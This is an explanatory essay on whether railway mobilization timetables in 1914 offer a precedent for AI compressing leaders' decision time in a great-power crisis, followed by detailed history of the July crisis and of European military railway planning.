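# Railways, mobilization timetables and 1914 as a precedent for AI-driven escalation

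## What is the 1914 comparison, and what happened that July?

The 1914 comparison likens the role of railways in the outbreak of the First World War to the role a newer technology might play in a future crisis between great powers. In 1914 the great powers of continental Europe relied on mass armies of reservists, who had gone home after their military service and had to return before the army could fight at full strength. Trains carried them to the frontiers on timetables that staff officers had worked out long in advance. Many writers have since argued that the timetables left statesmen no time to stop the war. Some analysts now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to hurry leaders in much the same way.

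The historian Francis Gavin (2017) examined the comparison most directly in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, but he asked what the railways of 1914 could teach about cyber weapons, not AI. In discussions of AI, 1914 tends to come up as a more general warning. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, used it that way when discussing American relations with China, as Bove (2023) reported in *Fortune*. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then the head of the Pentagon's AI centre, drew almost the opposite lesson, that the danger lies in being too slow. According to Breaking Defense (2020), he told an audience that the armies of 1914 had sent lancers against machine guns, and that commanders who kept to traditional planning against an enemy with AI would repeat the mistake.

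Still, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an AI race would speed up the development of military AI and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, which might lead governments to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

### The argument in four steps

As a chain of claims, the comparison runs like this:

1. A technology with civilian origins becomes the base of war plans.
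2. Those plans favour whichever side moves first.
3. Leaders lose decision time, which is the time they have to deliberate before they must act or lose an option.
4. A local crisis grows into a general war.

Each claim depends on the one before it. Historians dispute each one for 1914, and analysts do so for AI.

Nobody doubts that European armies planned their wars around trains, but there is dispute over how much the trains themselves decided, because the number and quality of the soldiers they carried counted for more in battle. Railways began in Britain in the early nineteenth century as a way to move goods and passengers, and Gavin traces Prussian interest in their military use to the 1840s. Between 1870 and 1914, Europe's track grew from 105,000 to 290,000 kilometres, according to Paul Ham's *War by train timetable*. Like railways, AI has both civilian and military uses. But rival staffs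 could count rails and locomotives, and they cannot count software in the same way. Gavin raises this difference for cyber weapons and calls the analogy an imperfect fit.

In 1914, the advantage of moving first came from the speed of assembly. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and could win only if its army was ready sooner than theirs. Its rivals knew the outline of its plan. According to the argument that Gavin reconstructs, every government therefore had reason in a crisis to start its trains early and to suspect that the others would too. Scholars disagree about whether railways helped attackers more than defenders, and they have a similar disagreement about AI. One danger described in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) is that a country that fears a quick defeat by machines, which react faster than people, might escalate early, in the worst case with nuclear weapons.

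The comparison is mainly about time. Pressure to mobilize left diplomats less time to work, and once the trains were running, staff officers could hardly stop or redirect them. A newsletter essay about AI, *AI: Experts, Experts Everywhere, But Who Knows What To Think?*, adds that planners scheduled these movements hour by hour and could never hold a full rehearsal, which would have been too large and would have alarmed the enemy. But Austria-Hungary took more than three weeks after the murders in Sarajevo to send its demands to Serbia. The political scientist Frank Zagare, whose *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe* (2009) is a game-theoretic study of the crisis, finds that no European government had made an irrevocable choice as late as 27 July. AI could also give leaders more time. *A Stable Nuclear Future* allows that automated processing of intelligence could do so by replacing fear of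 the worst with nearly live information about an adversary's forces. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) allows for better analysis and detection, but also for less time for verification and political judgment.

Many historians disagree with the argument's step from lost time to general war. Gavin himself concludes that political rivalries, not railways, caused the war. Hamilton and Herwig (2004), in *Decisions for War, 1914–1917*, trace it to choices that five, eight or perhaps ten people made in each capital. The argument must also account for the several crises that Europe came through in the preceding decade. *What is Escalation* (2024) cites them as an example of how the same kind of troop mobilization can precede calm in one crisis and trouble in another. No AI system has yet helped to turn a local crisis into a world war, so the dispute about AI rests on indirect evidence. In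 *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, escalation could arise from the interaction of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and the pressure to respond, so the argument doesn't require a machine that chooses to fight.

### Some terms

Mobilization means calling up reservists and bringing an army to war strength. A clerk in Lyon who had finished his service years before, for example, would read the notice, report to his depot and collect a rifle. Concentration means moving the mobilized army to assembly areas near the frontier. In 1914 armies did this by rail, and regiments from Brandenburg rode trains west towards the Belgian border. People often use "mobilization" for both, but a state could, in principle, fill up its regiments and leave them where they were.

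Governments could also order pre-mobilization measures, such as recalling troops from leave and guarding railways, before declaring mobilization.

A pre-emptive war is one that a state begins because it thinks the enemy is about to attack, as a general staff would if it learned that its neighbour's troop trains were heading for the border and struck before they could unload. In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects the balance of power to worsen. The Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Count Leopold von Berchtold, argued for one on 7 July 1914, when he urged his colleagues to settle accounts with Serbia before their enemies, Russia above all, grew stronger.

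The railway argument draws on both motives. Over a few days, a government might attack for fear that the enemy's trains would arrive before its own. Over several years, Germany's lead in mobilization speed was what scholars call a "wasting asset", because France and especially Russia planned to build more and better railways. If German leaders thought war was coming anyway, they had a reason to prefer it sooner.

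Crisis stability exists when neither side would gain by striking first if war looked possible. For example, if two states' armies would be equally safe behind their fortresses whoever moved first, each state could wait for the diplomats. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to defend itself make others less secure and prompt them to respond. Russian planners could regard new track towards their western border as protection, while German leaders feared that the same track would soon make Russia unbeatable.

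### The alliances and the July crisis

The great powers of Europe were divided into two groups. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy made up the Triple Alliance, and historians call the first two the Dual Alliance. France, Russia and Britain made up the Entente. France and Russia were full allies, but Britain had not promised to fight. Its foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, declined to commit it either way until the last days of the crisis, partly because the cabinet was divided. Serbia belonged to neither group, but Russia saw itself as the protector of the Slavic peoples, including the Serbs.

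Accounts differ on how much these ties contributed to the war. An essay in *The New York Review of Books* says European diplomats had spent thirty years tying everything to everything else. Some specialists, including Otte (2014) in *July Crisis*, argue that the alliance system did not play a decisive role for much of the crisis.

The German war plan, which went back to the former chief of the general staff Alfred von Schlieffen, sent most of the army west to defeat France quickly while a smaller force held off Russia with Austro-Hungarian help. Trains would then carry the western troops east to fight Russia.

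The account below follows the historian Annika Mombauer's article *July Crisis 1914*, in 1914-1918-online, and Zagare's study. For the last days, it also uses The Open University's chronology, *The July Crisis*.

- 28 June: Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo.
- 5 July: Count Alexander von Hoyos, an Austro-Hungarian envoy, arrived in Berlin. Kaiser Wilhelm II promised Germany's full support, even if war with Russia followed. Historians call this promise the "blank cheque".
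- 7 July: Austro-Hungarian ministers agreed to present Serbia with demands that it would almost certainly refuse. Only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, dissented.
- 23 July: At 6 p.m. the Austro-Hungarian minister in Belgrade delivered the ultimatum, with a time limit of forty-eight hours.
- 25 July: Serbia accepted most of the demands, and Austria-Hungary broke off relations. The Tsar approved pre-mobilization measures throughout Russia, which began early the next day.
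- 28 July: Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.
- 29 July: Austro-Hungarian gunboats shelled Belgrade. Russia ordered partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary alone.
- 30 July: The Tsar ordered general mobilization, to begin the next day.
- 31 July: Germany demanded that Russia halt its mobilization within twelve hours. Austria-Hungary ordered general mobilization.
- 1 August: Germany declared war on Russia. France and Germany ordered general mobilization.
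- 2 August: German troops entered Luxembourg, and Germany demanded passage through Belgium.
- 3 August: Germany declared war on France.
- 4 August: German troops invaded Belgium, and Britain declared war on Germany.

Italy stayed neutral. Mombauer considers the Russian measures of 25 July already a partial mobilization, while Zagare treats them as separate from the order of 29 July. The dates above follow Zagare.

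How far these five weeks support a warning about AI depends on several narrower questions. How did a technology for carrying freight and passengers become so important to armies, and how did states bring it under military control? Why did Germany have only one war plan, and why did Russia have no workable way to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone? Did railways help the attacker or the defender? Why did Russia's early preparations alarm Germany, and did the timetables cause the war? How did 1914 become a lesson for nuclear and cyber crises before anyone applied it to AI? Why do some analysts expect AI to rush leaders into war, and what does the evidence show? Could AI give leaders more time instead, and where does its likeness to the railways break down?

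## How did a civilian technology gain such military weight?

Railways changed how fast an army moved, how many men could make the journey, what condition they arrived in and where their food came from.

A large column on foot covered about twelve miles (19 kilometres) a day and rested one day in seven, according to Pratt (1915), in *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest*. German troop trains in 1914 ran at only 30 kilometres an hour on the main lines, as *Railroads During Mobilization-4* explains, but they ran through the night. A train could therefore cover some 700 kilometres in twenty-four hours. Marching also wore armies out before they fought, whereas the French light infantry who travelled to Turin by rail in 1859 arrived without losing men or energy.

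Food also limited armies. On the march, soldiers and draught horses ate what the army could carry or take from farms along the road. Trains could bring bread and fodder from home as far as the railhead, the last station they could reach, and take the wounded back. By Pratt's figures, more than 89,000 of Germany's sick and wounded left the front by rail in the war of 1870–71.

One train did not carry many men; Austrian troop trains in 1859 averaged about 360. So the time an army needed to assemble depended less on train speed than on how many trains a line could take each day.

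Some soldiers were slow to see the military value of railways. In 1833 Friedrich Harkort, a Westphalian industrialist, argued for a line from Minden to Cologne partly because it would bring Prussian troops to the Rhine before the French could cross, and the newspapers made fun of him. A Berlin pamphlet of 1836 conceded that trains might be suitable for guns and ammunition, but argued that troops would arrive sooner on foot. As late as 1847 a leading German military writer set out to prove that even the best-run railway could not carry 10,000 infantry sixty miles in a day.

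### From Cracow to Königgrätz

In 1846 Prussia tried moving troops by rail on a modest scale, sending its Sixth Army Corps, just over 12,000 men with their horses, guns and wagons, to Cracow on two lines. Zeng (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence's Martial Turn*, says this movement carried 14,500 men in two days, but those figures match a journey that Pratt dates to 1851 and probably belong to it.

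Austria's experience was more instructive because its first attempt went badly. In the early winter of 1850 it took twenty-six days to move 75,000 men and 8,000 horses about 150 miles to the Silesian frontier, and the men could have walked there in the same time. The line had a single track, staff and wagons were short, the weather was bad, and nobody had prepared. The following year a division of 14,500 men travelled 187 miles from Cracow to Hradisch in two days. Pratt estimates that marching would have taken fifteen days, though his own assumptions give closer to eighteen. Comparing the two movements overstates the improvement, because a division is much easier to transport than an army. But Austria rewrote its rules for troop trains after 1850, and in 1853 it carried out another large movement without stopping civilian traffic.

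In 1859 France and Sardinia fought Austria in northern Italy, and both sides moved troops by rail. Between 20 and 30 April the Paris–Lyons company carried 75,966 men and 4,469 horses from Paris towards the war. Pratt estimates that the same journey would have taken sixty days on foot. Austria's First Corps, some 40,000 men, got from Prague to Verona in fourteen days instead of sixty-four, even though it had to march across a gap in the railway between Innsbruck and Bozen. Trains also delivered soldiers straight into battle at Montebello, where the Austrians watched one train after another arrive from Voghera, unload and go back for more.

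The French supply service did not keep up. On 25 June, the day after their victory at Solferino, the French troops had only mouldy biscuit to eat and their horses had no fodder, so the army could not pursue the Austrians.

When Prussia fought Austria in 1866, it used five railways at once to move its army to the war zone, while Austria had one, running north from Vienna. Zeng says Prussia moved 197,000 men and 55,000 horses in two days, which cannot be right. According to Pratt's figures, a German line in 1870 carried about twelve trains a day, with roughly 290 men in each. At that rate, five lines would have needed about eleven days to move 197,000 men.

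In 1866, rail moved the Prussian army in about a third of the time that roads would have taken, and within seven days of crossing the frontier the Prussians had routed the main Austrian army at Königgrätz. Supply went less well. Contractors and officers sent food forward as fast as they could, but nobody had arranged to unload it, and the stations near the army became blocked. Each railway company looked after its own wagons and ignored shortages elsewhere. One East Prussian battalion went in exactly the wrong direction. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the Prussian general staff, then supervised a committee of officers and railway officials who studied these failures, and by May 1867 Prussia had a new, secret regulation.

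### France in 1870

When France went to war in July 1870, its railways were in some respects better than Germany's. State engineers held French companies to strict specifications, while the Germans tended to lay single track, as Mitchell (1992) points out in *The Great Train Race*. The French companies' first troop train left Paris on 16 July, within a day of the government's call and eight days before the German movement to the frontier began.

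| | German states | France |
|---|---|---|
| Railways to the frontier | 9 | 4 |
| Period | 24 July–3 August | 16 July–4 August |
| Days | 11 | 19 |
| Men | 350,000 | 300,000 |
| Horses | 87,000 | 64,700 |
| Guns and road vehicles | 8,400 | 6,600 |
| Men per line per day | about 3,500 | about 3,900 |

The loads and dates come from Pratt, and the number of lines comes from Ham. The last row is calculated by dividing these figures and assumes that all the French troops used the four frontier lines. If they did, each French line carried slightly more men per day than each German one, but Germany had more than twice as many lines.

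Other accounts put the German total higher. HistoryNet reports that thirteen corps and nearly half a million men reached their assembly areas in eleven days, and Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* gives figures of 462,000 Germans and 270,000 French on the frontier. Some German trains also ran late. On one route scheduled to take forty hours, the first train was on time, but the second took fifty hours longer than scheduled. Pratt published his book in wartime Britain and wanted to discredit the legend of German efficiency, but he took some of these delays from a German writer on tactics.

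The railways alone do not explain the French collapse in 1870, and the French failures happened mostly at the stations. *French Mobilization in 1870* (2013) reports that the French did not distinguish mobilization from concentration and carried out both at once. German regiments took in their reservists and equipment at home before boarding their trains, while French regiments boarded at whatever strength they had. One French regiment might have a third as many men as another, but the railway provided the same number of carriages for both. Rather than send trains off half empty, railway staff usually filled them with whoever and whatever was on the platform. Infantry, gunners, stray reservists, horses and stores travelled together, and the men were often without their own officers. On 21 July a general telegraphed from Belfort that he could find neither his brigade nor his divisional commander,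 and asked what he should do. By August the station at Reims needed protection from 4,000 to 5,000 "lost" soldiers who wanted to plunder the supply wagons.

Nobody controlled the traffic. Orders reached the railway officials from the war ministry, the general staff, the supply service and individual officers from every branch of the army, each of whom wanted priority. At Metz the army asked for trains to carry a corps of 30,000 men. The railway collected forty trains and had them waiting, ready to leave, but no troops came. The army cancelled the order, repeated it and cancelled it again.

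The French also failed to unload their wagons promptly. Metz could have cleared 930 a day if someone had organized the work, but the supply officers there refused to start without orders because they did not know whether the troops would stay. Elsewhere, officers kept wagons loaded so that their stores could follow the army. The wagons filled the sidings and then the main lines. The chief supply officer at Metz telegraphed Paris for a million rations when much of what he lacked may have been in the wagons outside. During the war, the Germans captured 16,000 French wagons.

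The German supply trains ended up in much the same state. On 5 September, 2,322 loaded wagons stood on five lines with enough food to feed the Second Army for twenty-six days, while many German soldiers went hungry. But the German trouble started after the regiments had reached the frontier complete, whereas the French trouble came while they were still trying to assemble an army.

### How many days an army takes

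By 1914 staff officers could calculate in advance how long it would take to concentrate an army by rail. A German army corps had about 40,000 men, according to StrategyPage's *Rail Requirements, German Army Corps, 1914*. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* gives about 140 trains for an army corps and about 85 for a reserve corps. The military historian Martin van Creveld, whom Derrick quotes, puts the capacity of a double-track line on the eve of the war at sixty trains a day, up from twelve in 1870. His figure for single track is forty, because loaded trains going out and empty trains coming back have to pass each other at stations instead of using separate tracks.

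One corps on one double-track line therefore needs 140 ÷ 60, or two and a third days. Germany had thirteen such lines in the west. Suppose it gave each of them two full corps:

- trains to run: 26 corps × 140 = 3,640
- trains per day: 13 lines × 60 = 780
- days needed: 3,640 ÷ 780 = 4⅔

This is only the time the trains take to leave. The last train must still make its journey, and some troops from Pomerania and Silesia spent up to four days on theirs. StrategyPage also counts ammunition and food, which doubles the number of trains per corps to 280 and raises the result to nine and a third days. That is close to the roughly nine days that the main German movement to the frontiers took in August 1914, but the match is partly luck because the real army mixed full corps, reserve corps and cavalry.

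A fourteenth line would raise the daily total to 840 trains and cut the time, on the first figure, from four and two-thirds days to four and a third, a saving of eight hours. A country with only four lines, as France had in 1870, would need just over fifteen days to move the same army, and a fifth line would save it three days. In general, an added line cuts the time by the old time divided by the new number of lines, so the side with fewer lines gains more from each one it adds.

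All this assumes that no unplanned trains run. The German military timetable ran a train every twenty minutes on a double-track line, or seventy-two a day if every slot was used. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* gives a plan of 660 trains a day on each of the thirteen lines, but that must be the total for all thirteen, about fifty-one per line. So the plan left some slots empty, and planners also chose the slow speed to leave some slack for trains that broke down or ran late.

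An unplanned train could run if there was a free gap in the timetable and every station along the route knew about it. Otherwise it took another train's place and made every train behind it at least twenty minutes late. These delays would hardly have mattered on an isolated line, but the lines met at bridges and junctions. The Hohenzollern bridge over the Rhine carried 2,150 trains in the first week of August 1914. A train that missed its turn there might arrive when another unit was at its platform, and its empty wagons would go back late for the next load. One train also could not replace another, because a battery's guns might be in one and its horses in the next.

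A sudden change of plan would usually involve many trains. Moving a single corps that was not in the timetable would take 140 extra trains, enough to fill a line to capacity for two and a third days. The forty trains that stood at Metz in 1870 equaled more than three days' traffic on a double-track line of that time. British planners also worried about sudden changes. *A fruitful collaboration*, a study of British mobilization planning before 1914, cites an author who argued that the railways needed their orders in advance so that a rush of unplanned traffic would not clog the network.

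### Reservists and staff officers

Britain had railways before any other country, and in 1846 its War Office issued rules for sending troops and baggage by train. But it treated the railway mainly as a convenience. Pratt attributes this to geography. As an island, Britain had no land frontier to reach before a neighbour did. It also had no mass army of conscripts to move, so we cannot tell from its case whether geography or army size mattered more.

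The link between railways and reservists is easier to see on the Continent. Reservists living at home cost a state little until it called them up, but they would have gathered slowly without trains. If a state had no reservists, trains would only have delivered its small army a little earlier.

France in 1870 came close to that second case. *French Mobilization in 1870* puts the imperial army at 350,000 soldiers and non-commissioned officers, including men on leave, when about 80,000 of the country's troops were in Algeria and 8,000 in Rome. Napoleon III believed that he could have 400,000 men ready within two weeks, though his war minister, Edmond Leboeuf, had told him that even 250,000 would be difficult. Better stations would have spared the French much misery, but they would not have given the army more men.

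Prussia had organized its army so that regiments could fill up with reservists before boarding their trains. Moltke gave each battalion a permanent home in one of ten corps districts (seventeen after 1866), according to an unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare. A reservist could then join a regiment close to where he lived. Pratt reports that regiments also filled up before boarding in 1870.

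Moving armies by rail also took detailed calculation. Pratt lists what the military timetables required: how many wagons a unit of infantry, cavalry or artillery needed, how long each unit took to board and get off, how closely trains could follow one another, and how far apart trains from different places had to reach a shared station. The work needed both officers, who knew how many horses a battery had, and railway managers, who knew how long a platform took to clear. Prussia's general staff under Moltke, which had sixty officers according to the Weapons and Warfare article, could bring such people together in peacetime. France tried the same thing in 1869, when its war minister, Marshal Niel, set up a commission of officers and railway managers, but Niel died and the commission's scheme lapsed before the war.

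Zeng, who uses the railway as a model for AI, calls it a dual-use technology, one that serves both civilian and military purposes. Zeng argues that such a technology strengthens an army indirectly, through mobilization and supply, and that the first user's lead does not last because rivals can copy the technology. The railway lines to the Franco-German frontier fit this pattern. By Ham's count, France went from four lines in 1870 to twelve by 1886 and sixteen by 1913, while Germany went from nine to thirteen. France also adopted universal conscription and built a trained reserve after its defeat. By 1914 each French line could deliver three army corps, and Germany had lost the advantage in lines that had served it well in 1870.

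## How did states bring the railways under military control?

No army could run a railway without the drivers, signalmen and clerks who handled civilian traffic in peacetime. Armies also wanted second tracks and long platforms in places with little ordinary traffic. A government could buy the railways, subsidize them, tell private companies where to build, or give itself the power to seize them in an emergency. The four powers combined these methods differently.

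| | Germany | France | Russia | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners by 1914 | the states, above all Prussia | private companies, and the state for one network | mostly the state | private companies |
| Share of lines with two or more tracks | 38% | 43% | 27% | 56% |
| Lines to the frontier | 13 in the west | 16 | 8 | no land frontier |

Most of these figures come from Ham, who draws on the historian David Stevenson. The Russian total covers the borders with both Germany and Austria-Hungary and comes from Luntinen's *French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914* (1984), which takes it from French military archives. The mobilizations also differed in size. By Ham's figures, Germany needed 20,800 trains to mobilize its army, France 10,000 and Britain 1,000.

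### Germany: the state as owner

Prussia originally meant to leave its railways to private owners. According to Mitchell, it became less committed to this after 1848, when the government needed to connect outlying provinces, especially East Prussia, to the rest of the kingdom. In the 1870s Chancellor Otto von Bismarck proposed an imperial railway running from Frankfurt to Danzig and from Hamburg to Munich, but the smaller German states and the private owners resisted. Prussia then bought almost every line north of the river Main and ran them itself. This came close to nationalization, because Prussia held more than half of the empire's territory and nearly two-thirds of its people. Ham dates the purchases from 1879 and attributes them to military needs.

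The army already had experience sharing control of the railways. In 1870, according to HistoryNet, a commission of officers and civilian officials supervised each line to the French frontier, and Prussia cut back civilian traffic while the troops moved. Before 1914 the general staff had a railway section whose specialists worked closely with the civil railway administration in peacetime. Officers who wanted a longer platform could deal with another branch of the state instead of with shareholders. *A fruitful collaboration* cites the historian Mark Stoneman, who calls the railway section a "linchpin" of German war planning.

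Such works were hard to hide, because a corps that arrived in 140 trains needed far more ramps for its horses and guns than local farmers did. Phillips reports in *Henry Wilson and the role of civil-military cooperation* that in the summer of 1910 Brigadier-General Henry Wilson, soon to take charge of war planning at the British War Office, noted new German railways near Luxembourg out of all proportion to peacetime traffic. A year later General Auguste Dubail, the French chief of staff, told his Russian counterpart that new German tracks, workshops and unloading ramps in the west were further proof that Germany would send most of its army against France.

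Stieve (1926) prints the minutes of that meeting in *Im Dunkel der europäischen Geheimdiplomatie*. The German foreign ministry commissioned his collection, and its subtitle accuses the Russian ambassador in Paris of a policy of war, so the selection is partisan. But the French government later published the staff minutes too, and Luntinen's account of the talks from the French side agrees with them.

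### France: companies under state direction

France kept its private railway companies, but the state decided much of what they built. The railway law of 1842 made Paris the hub of lines to all parts of the country. Adolphe Thiers, a leading politician, had wanted to begin with a single route from the Channel to the Mediterranean, partly because it could carry troops anywhere between the Belgian frontier and Algeria. Parliament rejected his proposal.

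After France's defeat in 1870, Léon Gambetta and other republicans called for the railways to be nationalized. Opposition from business interests and liberals stopped them, so the state looked for other ways to influence the companies. In the late 1870s the minister of public works, Charles de Freycinet, subsidized a large programme of secondary lines, including nearly 8,000 kilometres that Mitchell describes as a covert network of military connections. France built an average of 587 kilometres of track a year between 1868 and 1879, 1,128 between 1880 and 1885, and 322 between 1893 and 1906. Freycinet also created new committees to oversee the companies' operations and technical standards. For military matters, each large network had a commission on which an army officer served with a senior company manager.

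The French army could block a railway more easily than it could make the companies serve the national interest. Germany had annexed Alsace in 1871, and only two main lines joined it to central France, one at each end of the Vosges mountains. Merchants on both sides wanted a line through the middle and publicized nine possible routes on a postcard. French planners rejected all nine because a German army could have used any of them to reach the fortress of Épinal quickly. They proposed a tunnel between Épinal and Belfort instead, entirely on French soil, and the dispute ended in deadlock.

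From about 1900 the French railway companies bought a third of their locomotives from Germany, whose factories built 1,500 a year while French factories built 500 at most. Some of the engines that pulled French troop trains in 1914 were therefore probably German. Government officials objected that the purchases strengthened Germany's hold on the European economy. The companies' defenders replied that private firms had to look after their investors first.

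### Britain: the power to seize, then a plan

The Regulation of the Forces Act of 1871 allowed the British government to take over the railways at mobilization, but it included no plan for how the army would use the trains. Until 1911, the government forbade its planners to discuss moving the expeditionary force, the army Britain would send abroad, with the railway companies that would carry it.

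The army and the railway companies worked together every year on the army's manoeuvres, so Ham goes too far in writing that they had little or no contact before 1914. In 1910 the London and South-Western Railway ran 137 trains for 26,000 men and 8,000 horses at the height of the holiday season. In 1912 the small station at Potton in Bedfordshire received more than 8,000 men and nearly 2,000 horses in about thirty-six hours. But the two sides had not planned for a war on the Continent. When Wilson became director of military operations in August 1910, he found a scheme that was not detailed enough to carry out. In January 1911 he told the chief of the general staff that no timetable from his office had practical value until the companies had gone through it. The government lifted the ban that month.

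*A fruitful collaboration* and Phillips both describe the method that followed. The War Office told the companies what each unit consisted of, where it would board, and the day and hour it had to reach its port. Most of the force would sail from Southampton, which belonged to the London and South-Western. A clerk at that company worked backwards from a train's arrival time to the time it had to enter the company's lines. The neighbouring company then traced the train back from that time across its own network, and so on to the station where the soldiers would board. If two trains clashed, Wilson's office decided which mattered more.

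Every year the army changed the make-up of some units, which changed their trains and, in turn, other trains on the same lines. In the winter of 1912–13 the London and North Western Railway had to set up a special department to handle the revisions. The next set of changes arrived in December 1913, and planners expected to need four months to work them in. The revised scheme took effect on 1 April 1914 and became the basis for the army's movement that August.

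Planning on this scale left Britain with few alternatives. Wilson's scheme placed the force beside the French army, though some British officers preferred to use it elsewhere. According to Phillips, Wilson won priority for his scheme by planning it thoroughly while the alternatives went unplanned. The trains could have served another strategy, but nobody had written timetables for one. Most members of Parliament learned of the scheme only on 3 August 1914.

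Britain also paid for some military works. The government secretly gave the London and South-Western Railway public money to remove the one serious bottleneck on the British network and to extend the track inside the port of Southampton to thirty-seven miles.

### Russia: state lines and French money

Russia had nationalized most of its railways by 1914, partly, it said, because private operators had performed poorly in the war with Turkey in 1877–78. But its network was thin for an empire of that size. French officers estimated that a Russian line could carry about fourteen military trains a day on a single track and thirty-two on a double track, the latter roughly half of what a double-track line could carry in western Europe. A Russian corps needed about 130 trains, so it would occupy a single-track line for more than nine days and a double-track line for four. Russia had only eight lines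 from the interior to the frontier and twenty-seven corps in its European provinces, so several corps had to share each line.

Russia's railways also had to switch to military operation, which took five or six days, and even then a quarter of their capacity remained for civilian needs. General Yakov Zhilinsky, the Russian chief of staff, pointed out to the French in 1912 that their railways were always ready, whereas his had to mobilize along with the army. Lieutenant-Colonel Alfred Knox, a British attaché, reported that Russian troops never practised getting on and off trains.

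The alliance with Russia helped France most if Germany had to fight on both sides at once, and every day that the Russians were late gave the Germans another day against France alone. In July 1912 Zhilinsky's French counterpart, General Joseph Joffre, proposed that Russia lay second tracks on the line from St Petersburg through Riga and on the single-track stretches of the line from Orel to Warsaw. He also proposed four tracks where two main lines ran together. The lines from Moscow and Orel, for example, met just before Brest-Litovsk. If both had two tracks, they could bring sixty-four trains a day to a shared stretch that could carry only thirty-two. French planners expected the extra tracks on the St Petersburg and Orel lines to save four days.

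Joffre also wanted Russia to convert the lines from Warsaw towards Thorn and Cracow from the narrower European gauge to the Russian one, so that trains from the interior could reach the border without reloading. Zhilinsky replied that Russia had already bought those lines for this purpose. He refused the second track through Riga because the line lay too close to the enemy's frontier to be of much use. He also warned that the state couldn't simply order private companies to build.

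The French kept pressing Russia about its railways. Raymond Poincaré, the prime minister, raised them with the Tsar in August 1912, and Théophile Delcassé, the next ambassador to St Petersburg, continued to bring them up. The Tsar and his ministers approved the staffs' programme in March 1913 and further lines that summer. Delcassé observed that France could always put in a "useful word" when it authorized Russia's annual loans in Paris.

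The terms that followed were explicit. In June 1913 the head of the Paris stockbrokers told Vladimir Kokovtsov, who was both Russia's prime minister and its finance minister, that France would let Russia raise 400 to 500 million francs a year on the Paris market for railways throughout the empire. Two conditions applied:

- Russia had to start at once on the strategic lines it had planned with the French general staff.
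- Russia had to increase the peacetime strength of its army considerably.

The French government confirmed the offer in writing in August. Luntinen gives the amount in roubles, which would make it more than twice as large, but the letters Stieve prints clearly give it in francs.

Kokovtsov readily accepted, as Russia needed new railways for its growing economy. He told the foreign minister that neither condition should cause much difficulty, because the army already planned to add 360,000 men and the state was preparing to build lines in the west. France had in effect attached a military condition to money that Russia wanted mainly for civilian reasons, so it is hard to say how much the strategic lines alone cost.

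The loans would come from French investors rather than the French treasury. The investors would buy bonds, and the Russian state would owe them the money or guarantee the debt. Kokovtsov complained that French taxes on railway bonds already came to between 7 and 11 per cent of the capital. France's direct spending on its own lines was modest by comparison. In 1912 it set aside 11 million francs to speed up its army's concentration by a day or two.

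In December 1913 the two governments agreed on a loan of 2.5 billion francs, equal to five years at the higher rate. According to Ham, it was to pay for 5,330 kilometres of strategic lines between 1914 and 1918. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, calculates from German documents that by the end of the programme, in 1917 or 1918, Russia would have been able to move its mobilized divisions to their assembly areas up to 30 per cent faster.

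### The race to the frontier

Mitchell calls the "great train race" between France and Germany arguably more fundamental than the naval race between Britain and Germany, but does not claim that it led directly to war. Stevenson's *War by timetable?* (1999) extended the idea of a railway race to the years before 1914 in general. By those years, France had long since overtaken Germany in lines to their common frontier.

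Staff officers measured the result in days after mobilization began. In 1911 the French planned to be ready to attack on the twelfth day, and Dubail believed they could concentrate as fast as the Germans. By August 1913 Joffre expected most of his fighting troops to be in place on the tenth day and to attack the next morning. He had promised to shorten the concentration by one or two days (Ham misreads this as a reduction to two days under the new French war plan), enough to put France ahead of Germany within a year. But Germany passed a new army law in 1913, and both chiefs of staff expected it to shorten German mobilization too.

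In 1900 the Russian general staff promised to attack Germany on the eighteenth day of mobilization. In 1910 the date slipped to about the twentieth, after Russia had moved some peacetime garrisons away from the frontier. In 1911 Zhilinsky promised the fifteenth day, and he repeated the promise in 1912 and 1913, before the new lines existed. He could promise this because he did not plan to wait for the whole army. Under the 1912 plan, about thirty-eight infantry divisions would have arrived by the fifteenth day and about fifty-four by the thirty-sixth. Luntinen thinks the promise was consistent with the Russian plans, but French staff officers still believed that a full offensive could not start before the twenty-third day.

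Zhilinsky told Joffre in 1912 that new railway lines in Asia Minor would let Turkey mobilize faster and might force Russia to keep more troops there. Austria-Hungary considered building lines in Bosnia because it feared a Serbian attack.

Railways were still a smaller part of the arms race on land than manpower. Stevenson describes that race as mainly a competition to train more soldiers and have them ready sooner, in which Germany, France, Austria-Hungary and Russia all passed new army laws between 1912 and 1914. He adds that railway spending would probably have grown much larger if peace had lasted.

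The German general staff nevertheless took the Russian programme seriously. Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, its chief since 1906, called the French loan "one of the most sensitive strategic blows" that France had dealt Germany since the war of 1870, as Ham quotes him. He believed that the French and Russian networks together would bring a decisive turn against Germany. Stevenson's sources for the programme include letters that Moltke sent to the chancellor on 15 December 1913 and 11 July 1914, the second two weeks after the murders in Sarajevo.

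The danger Moltke described was still some years away. Even if the 30 per cent saving had applied to all twenty-three days that French officers allowed for a full Russian concentration, Russia would have gained about a week. But a week mattered a great deal because Germany counted on defeating France before the Russians were ready. In 1914 the general staff planned new trunk railways and fortifications in the east to keep its strategy workable, but the war began before Germany could build them. Some men in Berlin had meanwhile considered a preventive war.

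## Why did Germany have one war plan and Russia no workable partial mobilization?

Staff officers rewrote their railway plans every year. In 1914 the new British scheme and the German mobilization year both began on 1 April. The German general staff decided which armies would assemble where, and its railway section then worked out the trains for each unit. This took most of a year, so in July a government could carry out only the movements that officers had prepared by the spring and would have to improvise anything else.

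In July 1914, ministers were limited both by tracks, stations and distances and by what planners had chosen to prepare. They often could not tell the two kinds of limit apart, because officers had told them little or had told them something that turned out to be wrong.

### Germany's march to the west

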